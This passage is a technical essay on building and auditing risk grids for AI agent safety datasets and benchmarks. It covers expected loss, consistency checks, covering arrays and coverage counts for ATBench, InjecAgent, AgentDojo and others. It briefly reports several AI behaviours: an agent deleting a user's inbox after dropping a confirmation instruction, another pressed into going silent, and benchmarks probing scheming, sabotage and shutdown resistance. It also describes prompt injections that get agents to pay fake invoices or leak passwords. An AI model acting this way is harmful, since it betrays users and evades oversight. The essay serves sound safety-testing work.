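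Attackers can also repeat and improve their attempts. If each planted email has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64%. According to Syed and colleagues, planted instructions worked on a GPT-4 agent in about one in four of a benchmark's 1,054 test cases, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the agent.

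A designer shouldn't always plan for the highest failure rate, because attacks take resources and attackers have goals. A weakness that exposes only the lunch menu isn't worth much to them. She should look for the cell where the attacker's success rate and the value of the prize are both high, and check again after each fix, because a determined attacker will move to the next-best cell.

### Expected loss, and a rule for catastrophes

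A designer can estimate the expected loss for each cell of the grid, with a range for every number, instead of giving the cell a colour. Here are two cells for the office assistant, again with invented figures.

| | Duplicate invoice paid | Only copy of tax records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with the hazard (e) | 0.2% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Agent's failure rate (f) | 10% to 30% | 5% to 40% |
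| Chance nobody catches it (u) | 30% to 80% | 50% to 100% |
| Loss (L) | $500 to $5,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $0.03 to $12 | $0.05 to $80 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so these estimates can't show which cell is worse. A matrix would have hidden this by giving each a colour. The table also shows what to measure next. For the tax records, e and L each vary by a factor of ten, so looking through the firm's shared drives would narrow the range more than another round of agent tests. (Multiplying all the lowest or all the highest values exaggerates the uncertainty, since the extremes rarely coincide. A simulation that draws values from each range would give a narrower result.)

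Wall recommends estimating the full distribution of losses and weighting each outcome by how much the decision maker wants to avoid it, which still requires judgement. In his earthquake example, the decision depends partly on a reference point, the cost above which the manager feels that she has lost. The risk is significant if the reference point is 20 and isn't if it is above about 27.8. But someone who disagrees with a stated reference point can change it and see the result, which is harder to do with a colour in a risk matrix.

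Expected loss works badly for catastrophes, because very low failure rates are impractical to verify by testing. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a loss of $10M in a situation that arises once in 10,000 tasks, the expected loss could still be as high as $10 per task. Showing that it is below ten cents would take about 30,000 clean runs. Expected loss is also a poor measure because a large number of successful bookings can't make up for a death.

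Cells with possible catastrophic harm therefore need a separate rule that doesn't depend on the estimated likelihood. *MIL-STD-882E* contains parts of such a rule. It advises against relying only on training, procedures or warnings when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, and prefers to remove the hazard by design. This advice is about training people, but it applies at least as well to agents, because training makes an agent less likely to fail but leaves it able to do the damage. Taking the deletion tool away from the assistant removes that hazard, and requiring a second person to approve each deletion protects the records even if the assistant fails.

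The rule needs a threshold, and two nearly identical cases on either side of it will get very different treatment, as they do in a matrix. A threshold set too low would stop the assistant from doing much of its work. The broker could apply the rule only to harm that threatens someone's life or the firm's survival, require an outside control for every cell with such harm, and use expected loss for the rest.

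## Crossing the axes and removing impossible combinations

Someone has to decide which cells the grid contains before the broker can estimate an expected loss for each one. The number of cells is the product of the number of values on each axis, so it grows quickly. The three axes of *ATBench* make 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 cells. The table below adds two more axes, severity and affected party, with four values each. The severity grades are L2 to L5, because L0 and L1 involve no completed harm and the rule for L6 is doubtful. The table then repeats the calculation with the longer lists in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

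| Axes | Cells | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|
| *ATBench*: 8 sources × 14 failures × 10 harms | 1,120 | 332 |
| The same with 4 severity grades | 4,480 | 460 |
| The same with 4 severity grades and 4 affected parties | 17,920 | 604 |
| *AgentDoG 1.5*: 15 sources × 21 failures × 11 harms | 3,465 | 711 |
| The same with 4 severity grades and 4 affected parties | 55,440 | 1,103 |

A pair is any two values from different axes, such as a malicious user and privacy harm. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of cells, and two of the methods below depend on that.

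A designer who wanted 20 examples in each of the 17,920 cells would need 358,400 trajectories, more than three times the 100,000 or so that the generator behind *AgentDoG* produced. Every new category adds more cells. One more source on the *AgentDoG 1.5* list adds 21 × 11 = 231, or 3,696 when crossed with severity and affected party. But many cells describe something that can't happen, so the designer doesn't have to fill them all.

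### Drawing one value from each axis

The Shanghai generators draw the labels for source (s), failure (f) and harm (h) independently, so the probability of a combination is P(s) × P(f) × P(h). This lets the designer control how often each value appears without listing any combinations. But contradictory combinations come up as often as sensible ones whose values are equally common.

Three combinations from the published categories show what can come out of such a draw.

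| Source | Failure mode | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent agent failure | Unauthorised information disclosure | Functional | Impossible by definition |
| Malicious user | Procedural deviation or inaction | Functional | Odd, but it has happened |
| Instructions hidden in a project's files | Sending content through the wrong channel | Privacy | Possible only with a messaging tool |

The first combination is impossible because disclosing confidential information is privacy harm, and functional harm is only for cases that fit no other category.

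The combination of a malicious user and inaction is possible, even though someone who misuses an agent usually wants it to do something. Ash, the agent that a researcher pressed into agreeing to leave its chat server, stopped answering other users as well. "Malicious user" is a reasonable label here because the researchers were trying to break the agents.

The last combination crosses a source that *AgentDoG 1.5* added for the coding agent Codex with a failure it added for the personal assistant OpenClaw. A coding agent that can only edit files and run tests has no messaging channels to confuse. If the agent can also post to a company's chat, a hidden instruction could make it post a log containing passwords in a channel that clients can read.

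#### Stories that fit the labels

In *AgentDoG*, a language model called the planner starts from the three labels. It first designs a task with several steps and reasons about how to embed the risk naturally. It then writes a structured plan with the task, the tools, the order of steps and the exact point where the risk enters. The published description doesn't include a way for the planner to reject a combination that makes no sense.

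A capable planner will usually find a story that fits the labels. For disclosure with functional harm, it might have the manager ask for a summary of three suppliers' bids. The assistant includes one supplier's confidential price, an argument follows, and the manager misses the deadline for a discount. Each label matches an event, but no reader would call the missed discount the main harm. The quality check in *AgentDoG* may make such endings more common, because it requires an observable or clearly implied outcome that matches the harm drawn.

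A guard model trained on this story would learn to label a leaked price as functional harm. The wrong label matters less for an assistant trained on the safe version, in which it leaves the price out of the summary, because that is good behaviour under any label. The designer would still count the example in the functional column and overestimate how many valid examples that column has.

### Checking pairs of values

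General morphological analysis has dealt with this problem since long before language models. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for questions such as how to design aircraft engines. The method lists the possible values of every factor and crosses them, as a risk grid does. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how to remove the combinations that contradict themselves:

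1. Take two axes and ask whether they restrict each other directly. If they don't, move on to the next two.
2. If they do, go through every pair of their values and ask whether the two can coexist. Mark the pair possible, borderline or impossible, and write down the reason immediately, because people forget it.
3. Note whether each restriction is formal (the definitions contradict each other), empirical (the world doesn't work that way) or normative (it ought not to happen).
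4. Delete every cell that contains an impossible pair.

This takes at most 332 judgements for the 1,120 cells and 604 for the 17,920 cells. Ritchey's main example, a model of how prepared Swedish rescue services were for hazardous materials accidents, needed at most 144 judgements for 768 combinations.

A risk grid needs stricter rules than a planning model about what counts as impossible. The Swedish fire chiefs ruled out having specialised equipment without proper training because they thought it was bad policy, although any service could have been in that position. That makes sense when choosing a policy, but in a risk grid the combinations that ought not to happen are the ones that need training examples, so designers should never delete a cell on normative grounds. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also advises labelling normative restrictions clearly and using them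 with care. His empirical category creates a similar problem because it includes highly improbable combinations. Designers of safety data should mark these as borderline and keep them.

Marking a single pair of categories as impossible can delete many cells. Ruling out information disclosure with functional harm correctly removes eight cells from the smaller grid and 128 from the larger one. But if a designer also ruled out public service harm with the operator as the affected party, reasoning that the public suffers when a service fails, that would delete 448 of the 17,920 cells. One of those cells could hold a case where an ambulance service's scheduling agent erases next week's rota and the staff rebuild it overnight without missing a call, so the service bears the whole loss.

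Ritchey also warns that when two axes are connected only through a third, restricting them directly as well can eliminate possible combinations. In a risk grid, the source mostly affects the harm through what the agent does. A designer who rules out a pairing of source and harm because she can't picture the path between them also rules out all fourteen failures that might connect them. Unless the definitions clash, it's safer to leave the table of sources and harms blank.

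The share of cells left is a rough check on the work. In most of Ritchey's models, it is between 1% and 10%, but he notes that far more cells remain in models of the distant future, because it is hard to rule things out with confidence. A risk grid resembles those models, so if only 10% of the 1,120 cells were left, the designer would probably have removed some real cases.

Checking categories in pairs can't catch every contradiction. A malicious user can harm himself, an unconfirmed action can harm the user, and a malicious user can get an agent to act without the confirmation it needed from somebody else. But if a malicious user explicitly orders an action that harms only himself, it is hard to see whose confirmation was missing.

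### Writing rules that depend on the tools

An explicit constraint is a rule that a program applies to each draw before it reaches the planner. It can involve three or more axes, so it can exclude the case of the user who harms only himself. It can also depend on the tools, which is useful because *AgentDoG* draws a set of candidate tools alongside the labels, and the tools may not fit the labels. For example, "choosing a malicious tool" means preferring it to a safer one, which an agent with a single payment tool can't do.

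The designer writes each rule as a condition, such as "if the failure is choosing a malicious tool, the tool set must contain a malicious tool and a safe one for the same job". The program draws the labels and tools and checks them against every rule. If a rule fails because a tool is missing, the program should add it, which turns the coding agent's misdirected log into a usable scenario. If the labels contradict each other regardless of the tools, the program draws again. Redrawing makes labels that conflict with many others rarer, so the designer has to correct the proportions afterwards.

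A plausible rule can remove realistic cases before anyone has seen them. For example, the insurance broker's assistant can read home addresses in the customer file. If it uses an ordinary email tool to send a client's new address to the violent former partner she has moved away from, she could be injured or killed. A designer would exclude this case by deciding that physical harm requires a tool that controls a device, plans a route or handles medical information.

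A rule can also become outdated. Ritchey's example of an empirical restriction is that nobody can prevent an earthquake "yet". Agents' tools change much faster than earthquake engineering, so a rule about what a coding agent can't do may be outdated by the next release. The designer should test each rule against recorded incidents and published cases before using it. A rule that malicious users never cause inaction would fail that test because of the Ash case.

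### Rejecting finished trajectories

The remaining method is to generate trajectories first and filter them afterwards. *AgentDoG* uses a program to check the form of each trajectory, including whether all turns are present, every tool exists and the tool calls are readable. A language model then checks that the risk enters through the labelled channel, that the agent fails in the way the label describes and that the outcome matches the labelled harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* also checks for impossible values, references to things that don't exist and implausible facts.

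*AgentDoG* kept about 52% of its draft trajectories and rejected the rest for incomplete turns, unreadable tool calls, mismatched labels or incoherent stories. The paper doesn't give the share rejected for each reason, so we can't tell how many rejections came from incoherent combinations and how many from bad formatting.

Filtering has the advantage of judging a whole story at once, including the tools and every axis. But it judges plausibility, and rare cases often look implausible. A model that has seen thousands of malicious users asking for data may well reject a story in which one persuades an agent to stay silent. The filter may also be worse at recognising some categories than others. When *ATBench* asked four models to name the harm in unsafe trajectories, none got more than 16% right for psychological harm, whereas some did well on financial harm. A filter should do better, because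 confirming a label is easier than choosing one out of ten. But if it has the same weaknesses, it will discard correct examples of psychological harm more often than correct examples of financial harm.

Forced stories can pass the filter because the planner wrote them to match the labels. That may partly explain why human auditors still found so many labels to correct in *ATBench*, although some of those trajectories may have had two reasonable labels.

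A designer can learn more from the filter if she records its pass rate for each cell. If none of 60 drafts for a cell passes, she can be 95% confident that the pass rate for such drafts is below about 5%. She should then read several of the rejected drafts to see whether the combination is impossible, the planner writes it badly or the filter wrongly judges it implausible.

Each method makes up for a weakness in another. Checking pairs takes little effort and produces a written reason for every deletion, so it makes sense to do it first and delete only formal contradictions. Constraints can then match the labels to the tools. The filter catches what both miss, and a person should read a sample of its rejections.

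### Covering every pair with 140 cases

Even without its impossible combinations, the grid may be too large to fill. Software testers have the same problem, because a program with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations. They use a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per setting. In a covering array for pairs, every pair of values from any two columns appears in at least one row. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) distinguishes this from an orthogonal array, in which every pair appears equally often. A covering array exists for every set of axes, but an orthogonal array may not.

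A covering array for the 1,120 cells needs at least 140 cases, because each case has one label per axis and so covers only one of the 14 × 10 = 140 pairs of a failure and a harm.

Exactly 140 cases are also enough to cover every pair of categories from different axes. One way is to number the failures from 0 to 13 and the harms from 0 to 9, and write one case for each combination of the two. The last digit of the two numbers' sum determines the source, with 0 to 7 standing for the eight sources and 8 and 9 allowing any source. Each failure is paired with every source because the ten harms produce all ten digits, and each harm is paired with every source because the fourteen failures also produce all ten.

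The same method assigns severity and the affected party. The last digit of f + 3h gives the severity and the last digit of f + 7h gives the party, where f and h are now the numbers of the failure and the harm. Digits 0 and 1 stand for the first value, 2 and 3 for the second, and so on, with 8 and 9 free again. The 140 cases then contain all 604 pairs, although they fill less than 1% of the 17,920 cells.

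Impossible combinations complicate this slightly. No case can pair information disclosure with functional harm, so the other pairs that case would have covered have to move to other cases. For the 3,465 cells of *AgentDoG 1.5*, covering every pair takes at least 21 × 15 = 315 cases. Covering every combination of three values across all five axes would take at least 1,120 cases, because the three longest axes alone have that many combinations.

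### What the evidence from software shows

Covering all pairs is worthwhile if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) presents evidence that they do. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. A test of all pairs would find this two-condition fault.

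| Software | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled in the US | Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of 109 flaws; the most complex needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures; none needed more than six |
| NASA's Remote Agent | Testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of flaw in the planning software, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |

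The 109 medical flaws came from 342 recalls, and the other reports weren't detailed enough to count the conditions. The true share could therefore be lower than 97%, especially if complicated faults are harder to describe. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies, in which the maximum number of conditions ranged from four to six, and calls the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of the six, the researchers had planted the errors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now recommends covering all combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but notes that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

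#### Whether it carries over to agents

Some agent failures seem to have this form. For example, an assistant pays a fake invoice because it reads a planted instruction and has a payment tool, and the rest of the situation hardly matters. But there are several reasons to doubt that the software results apply to agents in general.

The most important one concerns the axes. Kuhn and colleagues counted conditions that a tester can set, but of the three axes she can set only the source of the danger. The failure mode and the harm are results, and she can't order an agent to fail by skipping a confirmation. When a planner scripts a finished trajectory, a covering array over the three axes makes the set varied, but it isn't a search for the situations in which an agent fails. In a test of an agent that acts, the array's columns should be things the tester controls, such as the source, the tools,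 the owner of the data and how early the hazard appears.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose inputs take a few discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents meet neither condition. An agent's main input is language, in which a slightly different wording may change the result, and its steps depend on earlier ones. In some *ATBench* trajectories, the agent obtains something harmless in one episode, such as a permission, and misuses it in a second. The same labels could describe a run in which everything happens in one step, yet an agent might handle the short version well and fail the long one. Of the software in the table, NASA's Remote Agent is the most like today's agents, because it planned spacecraft operations without human intervention. Its results include the weakest one for pairs.

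Each case also needs repeated runs, because an agent may fail it on some runs and pass it on others. A conventional program that fails on a pair of settings will usually fail every time, so one test is enough. If an agent fails a case 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a test with 140 cases takes 4,060 runs. At a failure rate of 2%, each case needs 149 runs.

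A covering array is still a sensible way to choose the first 140 scenarios, because it takes little work and keeps a designer from repeating the same few combinations. An agent that passes all 140 may still fail when three or four conditions coincide, and nobody has shown how often agents fail this way.

### When the grid outgrows the budget

A designer who wants several examples in every cell has to reduce the grid. Suppose the broker's supplier has a budget of 6,000 trajectories and wants 20 per cell, which allows 300 cells. She could reduce the grid to that size as follows.

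1. **Check consistency before merging anything.** A merged cell is possible if any of the cells in it is possible, so she needs the detailed answers first.
2. **Drop the axis that people label least reliably.** That is the failure mode, as the test with graduate students showed. The other four *ATBench* axes make 8 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 1,280 cells.
3. **Merge values that call for the same response.** Ritchey's test is a good start: if two neighbouring values get the same marks against every other value, they can become one. But she also has to ask what the agent should do. *ATBench* groups malicious users and direct prompt injection under user input, and merging them would mix requests the agent should refuse with honest ones it should complete.
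4. **Recount.** The four sources of the office grid, plus one for false information and malicious tools, make five. Severity can shrink to L2 and everything above it. The affected party can shrink to the user and anyone else, because the user's consent covers only her own losses. With ten harms, that makes 5 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 200 cells.
5. **Split values that are too broad.** There is room for 100 more cells. Separating instructions planted in tool descriptions from those in messages and documents makes six sources and 240 cells, which need 4,800 trajectories.
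6. **Set aside examples for catastrophic harm.** Cells that threaten someone's life or the firm's survival shouldn't disappear into a merged cell, however rare they are. The remaining 1,200 trajectories can go there.
7. **Vary what the grid no longer records.** Within each cell, the 20 examples should use as many of the fourteen failure modes as fit. Otherwise, all 20 might show an assistant that forgot to ask for confirmation.

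She should also keep the original labels on every trajectory. If the agent later turns out to handle planted emails well and planted calendar invitations badly, she can split the merged cell again without relabeling the data.

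## Counting which combinations a dataset leaves empty

A designer with a budget for 6,000 new trajectories should first check which cells her existing data fill, or she may duplicate cases she already has. Counting the cases in each cell is easy, but it is harder to decide which cell a case belongs to, and whether a cell is empty because the combination can't occur or because nobody has written an example.

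### The audit procedure

1. **Fix the grid before opening the data.** Write down the axes, the categories and their definitions. A designer who looks at the data first tends to choose categories that they happen to fill.
2. **Map each dataset's own labels onto the grid.** For every label, list the grid values it could stand for. If there is only one, a program can convert it. If there are several or none, somebody has to read the cases.
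3. **Have two people code a sample.** They should work separately and without seeing the old labels, and a third person should settle disagreements. The sample should include cases from every label, because a purely random one may miss the rare labels.
4. **Count scenarios as well as rows.** Ten rewordings of one request are ten rows but only one scenario.
5. **Sort the zeros.** An impossible cell needs nothing, and an unsampled cell may need examples. In a third kind of cell, cases may exist but the labels don't separate them from their neighbours.
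6. **Report marginal and joint coverage separately.** Marginal coverage is the share of an axis's values that appear somewhere in the data. Joint coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number of possible ones.

Step 2 sometimes fails completely. ToolSafety, a dataset of about 14,290 examples for training models to use tools safely, labels harm as direct, indirect or multi-step. These labels don't show whether the harm is financial or who introduced the danger, so each label could fit almost any cell.

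The audit of *ATBench* is only a partial model for step 3, because its reviewers corrected existing labels instead of labeling cases from scratch. A separate sample also takes fairly little work. If two coders agree on 85% of cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way with 200 cases and about ten with 50.

Labelling errors can also make an empty cell look occupied. Suppose a dataset has 300 cases in which a planted instruction leads to a leak, and annotators mistake 1% of them for agent error. The cell for agent error and privacy harm then contains three cases that don't belong there, so somebody should read every case in a cell that has only a few.

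Marginal and joint coverage can differ greatly. Suppose the office assistant's designer has 400 cases. All the malicious users commit fraud, all the benign requests end with deleted folders, and all the planted instructions and agent errors leak data. Every source and every harm appears, so marginal coverage is 100% on both axes. But only four of the twelve cells contain cases, so joint coverage is 33%.

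A similar gap exists in published tests. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks that focus at least partly on an agent's memory. In the six devoted entirely to memory, the danger always comes from the agent's environment, usually because an attacker plants false material there. None tests what happens when an agent summarizes a long conversation to save space and drops a safety instruction from the summary. This has apparently happened in practice. Li and colleagues cite a user who told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox.

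### How many cases a cell needs

A tester may learn very little even from a cell that contains some cases. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it handles all ten cases in a cell correctly is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. After ten correct results, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about a quarter of the time.

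| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate the tester can't rule out (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the situations in the cell. Ten runs of a single scenario measure how reliably the agent handles that scenario, but give much weaker evidence about the rest of the cell.

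When there are many small cells, some are also likely to look safe by chance. If an agent failed 26% of the time in each of 80 cells, and a tester ran ten cases per cell, about four cells would show no failures. A tester who reported only those four would make the agent look safe in those cells.

A reasonable convention is to call a cell full if it has at least 59 different scenarios, thin if it has 1 to 58, and empty if it has none. The threshold depends on what the cell contains, since a 5% failure rate may be tolerable for a badly formatted summary but not for payments from the broker's client account.

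### The survey of 40 benchmarks

To survey the field, Li and colleagues searched four databases of papers between January and March 2026 and followed citations from well-known benchmarks. They kept reproducible benchmarks that explicitly measure the safety of agents able to use tools, run code or interact with an environment. This left 40 benchmarks, and they counted five related datasets and defences separately. The table shows their counts by source of pressure next to the office grid's risk sources.

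| Source of pressure | Benchmarks | Example | Nearest risk source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 13 | A planted instruction in a web page | Injected instruction |
| Interaction between agents | 9 | Agents that collude to raise prices | None |
| Task structure | 8 | A business target that tempts the agent to break a rule | Benign request executed unsafely, in part |
| The agent itself | 6 | An agent that resists being shut down | Agent error, in part |
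| User | 4 | An explicit request for a harmful task | Malicious user |

The two schemes fit badly in the last column. The six benchmarks about the agent itself test for tendencies such as scheming, sabotage and self-replication. None tests for honest mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong address. Li and colleagues treat such mistakes as tool misuse, which is not a source of pressure, so a benchmark can include many of them and still count under another source.

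Robustness is the only one of the ten categories that isn't a main target of any benchmark, though seven benchmarks touch on it. Li and colleagues use the term for properties such as behaving equally safely when a user rewords a request, and keeping one early mistake from spreading through later steps. They recommend that new benchmarks include at least five paraphrases of each case. In an audit, even a full cell may contain only one wording of a request.

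#### How far to trust the counts

The first author read each paper against a fixed rubric and assigned the benchmarks to the ten risk categories. Three language models then checked the resulting table for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of its 450 entries. Li and colleagues don't treat this as agreement between independent coders, noting that the models had seen the existing answers. They mention no second human coder and don't say who coded the source of pressure.

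Each benchmark also has only one code for its source, and some codes are debatable. MobileSafetyBench, which tests agents that operate phones, is coded under users, although 50 of its 250 tasks are planted instructions. AGENTSAFE, which gives 8,100 hazardous instructions to agents that control robots, is coded under task structure. So is SafeAgentBench, in which 450 of 750 household tasks are hazardous. Another coder could reasonably say that the user is asking for the harm in both. Moving these two would leave six benchmarks under users and six under task structure, instead of four and eight. The environment would still be the most common source, but users would no longer be the single rarest.

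The benchmarks also range in size from 40 scenarios to thousands. Weighting the totals by size is hard because 26 of the 45 entries lack either the number of tasks or the number of tools.

#### Whether the four benchmarks disagree

Li and colleagues compared twelve models using AgentHarm for malicious users, InjecAgent and AgentDojo for planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench for pressure to meet a target by breaking a rule. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

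The evidence for this result is weaker than it looks. One model couldn't finish AgentHarm, so W covers only the other eleven. Ten of those eleven scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. W would average about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so a value as low as 0.10 suggests that at least one benchmark ranks the models in roughly the opposite order to the others.

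That benchmark is AgentDojo, where GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 100%. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, has the lowest rate at 40%. Li and colleagues say this is because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. But when Owiredu-Ashley tested GPT-5.4 on some of AgentDojo's planted tasks, it never took a harmful action.

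Another explanation is that the column is inverted. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus a security score. If the software recorded a successful attack as 1, the subtraction would make the safest models look the least safe. They point out that the model rankings are consistent across most of AgentDojo's workspaces. That doesn't rule out an error in the formula, which would reverse the rankings in every workspace.

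The published rounded scores allow a rough check. With the standard correction for ties, they give a W of about 0.19, which differs from the published value but is still no better than chance. With the AgentDojo column reversed, W rises to about 0.56 and the p-value falls to about 0.01, so the benchmarks would agree fairly well. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, fits the reversal badly, because it would then obey only 8% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo but 42% in InjecAgent. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so such a gap is possible. Someone with the raw logs could quickly check whether the column is reversed.

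Until then, the consistency check is weak evidence that the source of danger matters. Testing each source separately still makes sense, because a single benchmark leaves most of the grid empty, whatever the rankings are.

### Eight datasets on one grid

The eight datasets below are among the best known. Six of them test agents that act, and ToolSafety is for training. ATBench tests models that judge finished trajectories, so its results aren't evidence of how agents behave.

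| Dataset | Size | Purpose | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 110 tasks, 440 with variants | Tests agents | Malicious user |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Tests agents | Injected instruction |
| AgentDojo | 629 attack cases | Tests agents | Injected instruction |
| ToolEmu | 144 cases | Tests agents with imitated tools | Hazards in the task |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 cases | Tests agents | Mixed |
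| OpenAgentSafety | 356 tasks | Tests agents with real tools | Users with good or bad intentions |
| ToolSafety | About 14,290 examples | Trains models | Unclear |
| *ATBench* | 1,000 trajectories, 497 unsafe | Tests judges | All eight of its own categories |

The share of cases attributed to malicious users depends heavily on how Agent-SafetyBench is classified. Li and colleagues put it under users, but its failure modes include calling tools with incomplete information and ignoring implicit risks, both of which can easily happen when the user means well. If all of its cases count as coming from malicious users, that source accounts for about 53% of the 4,623 cases in the six tests of acting agents. If they all count as benign requests executed unsafely, the share falls to about 10%. The true share is somewhere in between, and two people could estimate it by coding a few hundred cases.

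The next table applies the office grid to the other five tests of acting agents. The verdicts are estimates based on the sizes and categories Li and colleagues report and on each test's design. An exact audit would require counting individual cases.

| Risk source | Privacy harm | Financial harm | Damage to files or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Thin: part of OpenAgentSafety | Thin: about ten fraud tasks in AgentHarm | Thin: about ten cybercrime tasks in AgentHarm |
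| Benign request executed unsafely | Thin: ToolEmu, part of OpenAgentSafety | Thin: ToolEmu | Thin: ToolEmu, part of OpenAgentSafety |
| Injected instruction | Full: data theft in InjecAgent | Probably full: banking tasks in AgentDojo | Probably full: part of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases |
| Agent error | Empty as labelled | Empty as labelled | Empty as labelled |

The row for malicious users is thin because AgentHarm spreads 110 basic tasks across 11 categories of harm, an average of ten each. Its total of 440 counts four versions of every task. If an agent refuses all ten basic fraud tasks, its true failure rate on fraud could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Counting the variants as 40 independent cases would wrongly lower that limit to about 7%.

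ToolEmu has 144 cases across nine risk categories, an average of 16 per category. That is few for a row where the danger comes from ordinary work. OpenAgentSafety has 356 tasks, but they are divided by good and bad intentions as well as by kind of harm.

How full the row for injected instructions looks depends on what an auditor counts. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, which seem to be every possible pairing of 17 tools that a user might call with 62 that an attacker wants the agent to call (17 × 62 = 1,054). The 62 attacker tools cover two kinds of attack, direct harm and data theft, so at least one kind has no more than 31 tools. By the 59-scenario convention, that kind is full if the auditor counts pairings but thin if she counts attacker tools.

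A full cell can also be out of date. InjecAgent's attacks worked on a GPT-4 agent about one time in four, but when Li and colleagues tried them this year, the ordinary version had almost no effect on most models. They switched to a strengthened version, and ten of the twelve models still resisted all 50 cases. (Their confidence interval for zero out of 50 goes up to 7%, which is wider than the bound in the table above because it is two-sided and uses a different formula.) A tester would learn more about this cell from new attacks than from many more of the old ones.

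The agent-error row is empty because no label identifies such cases, though agents surely make mistakes of their own during ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety runs. The labels describe the task, so they can't show an error the agent makes when both the request and the environment are safe. To fill this row, an auditor has to read failed runs and ask whether a careful colleague would have seen a reason to stop. A test designer has to include ordinary tasks with no hazard and check in detail what the agent did.

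#### Severity and affected party

Hardly any of these datasets record severity. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, only ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench weight harm by severity in their scores. Li and colleagues argue that a benchmark gives little practical guidance if it treats an unnecessary notification like a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench both grade what an agent did in a run, so an auditor who wants to know how many severe cases ToolEmu contains before running it would have to grade the cases herself.

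ATBench also has no label for the affected party, and none of the categories that Li and colleagues describe for the other seven separates the user from other victims. An auditor can infer the victim from a few harm labels, such as public service harm, but not from financial harm. The designer therefore can't count how many cases let an agent practise refusing to risk somebody else's money.

### What 497 unsafe trajectories can fill

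ATBench has the most detailed labels of the eight datasets, with 1,120 possible combinations of source, failure and harm. Its 497 unsafe trajectories can fill at most 44% of these, and only if each trajectory has a different combination. If the generator drew all combinations with equal probability, some would repeat, and the trajectories would fill about 400, or 36%.

| Cells counted | Number of cells | Average unsafe trajectories per cell |
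|---|---|---|
| Sources alone | 8 | 62 |
| Harms alone | 10 | 50 |
| Failure modes alone | 14 | 36 |
| Sources × harms | 80 | 6.2 |
| Sources × failure modes | 112 | 4.4 |
| Failure modes × harms | 140 | 3.6 |
| All three axes | 1,120 | 0.44 |

Each individual category is probably covered, since each would have dozens of trajectories if they were evenly spread. An even draw would also leave hardly any of the 80 combinations of source and harm empty, but a typical combination would have only about six trajectories, and around four combinations would have two or fewer. By the convention above, all 80 would count as thin.

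The real distribution isn't quite even. The paper gives no counts by category, but some can be worked out from its accuracy figures. For trajectories with a malicious user, GPT-5.4 named the source correctly 73.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B 83.6%, which match 45 and 51 out of 61. That is close to the 62 that an even spread would give. For the failure of choosing a malicious tool, three models scored 5.6%, 16.7% and 22.2%, which match one, three and four out of 18. An even spread would give 36. If there are only 18 such trajectories, they can fill at most 18 of the 80 combinations of source and harm for that failure. (A multiple of 18 or 61 would fit the percentages as well, but it would mean a much more uneven dataset.)

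Adding the two versions for other agents still leaves most combinations empty. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports 296 unsafe trajectories in the OpenClaw version and 250 in the Codex version. All three versions together have 1,043, which could fill at most 30% of the 3,465 cells in the extended classification.

ATBench is meant to test whether judges can recognise sources, failures and harms, which requires enough cases in each category. These figures don't make it a bad dataset for that purpose, but it can't show how well a judge handles most combinations.

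A designer of training data also can't count how many examples of good behavior each cell has, because the 503 safe trajectories have no labels for source, failure and harm. The generator makes safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario, so she could copy the labels from the unsafe version to the safe one wherever both survive. She would have to read the safe versions first, because the generator has removed the risk from some of them, and a trajectory with no planted instruction, for example, doesn't show how to ignore one.

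Some gaps don't appear on the grid. For example, all the trajectories are in English. The authors also suspect that the simulated users are too thorough, because a language model tends to put all the background into one request, while real people write short requests and add details later. Ambiguous requests, such as the one about the two Danas, may therefore be rarer in the data than in an office. An auditor can find this gap only by adding a column for it, such as whether the request leaves out something the agent needs to know.

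### Gaps in tests and gaps in training

Everything counted so far, apart from ToolSafety, is test data. When a benchmark has an empty cell, its users won't see an agent fail on that combination. An empty cell in a training pool, the set of examples an agent learns from, means the agent gets no direct practice with that combination. Whether that hurts depends on how well the agent applies lessons from other cells.

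| | Tests cover the cell | Tests miss the cell |
|---|---|---|
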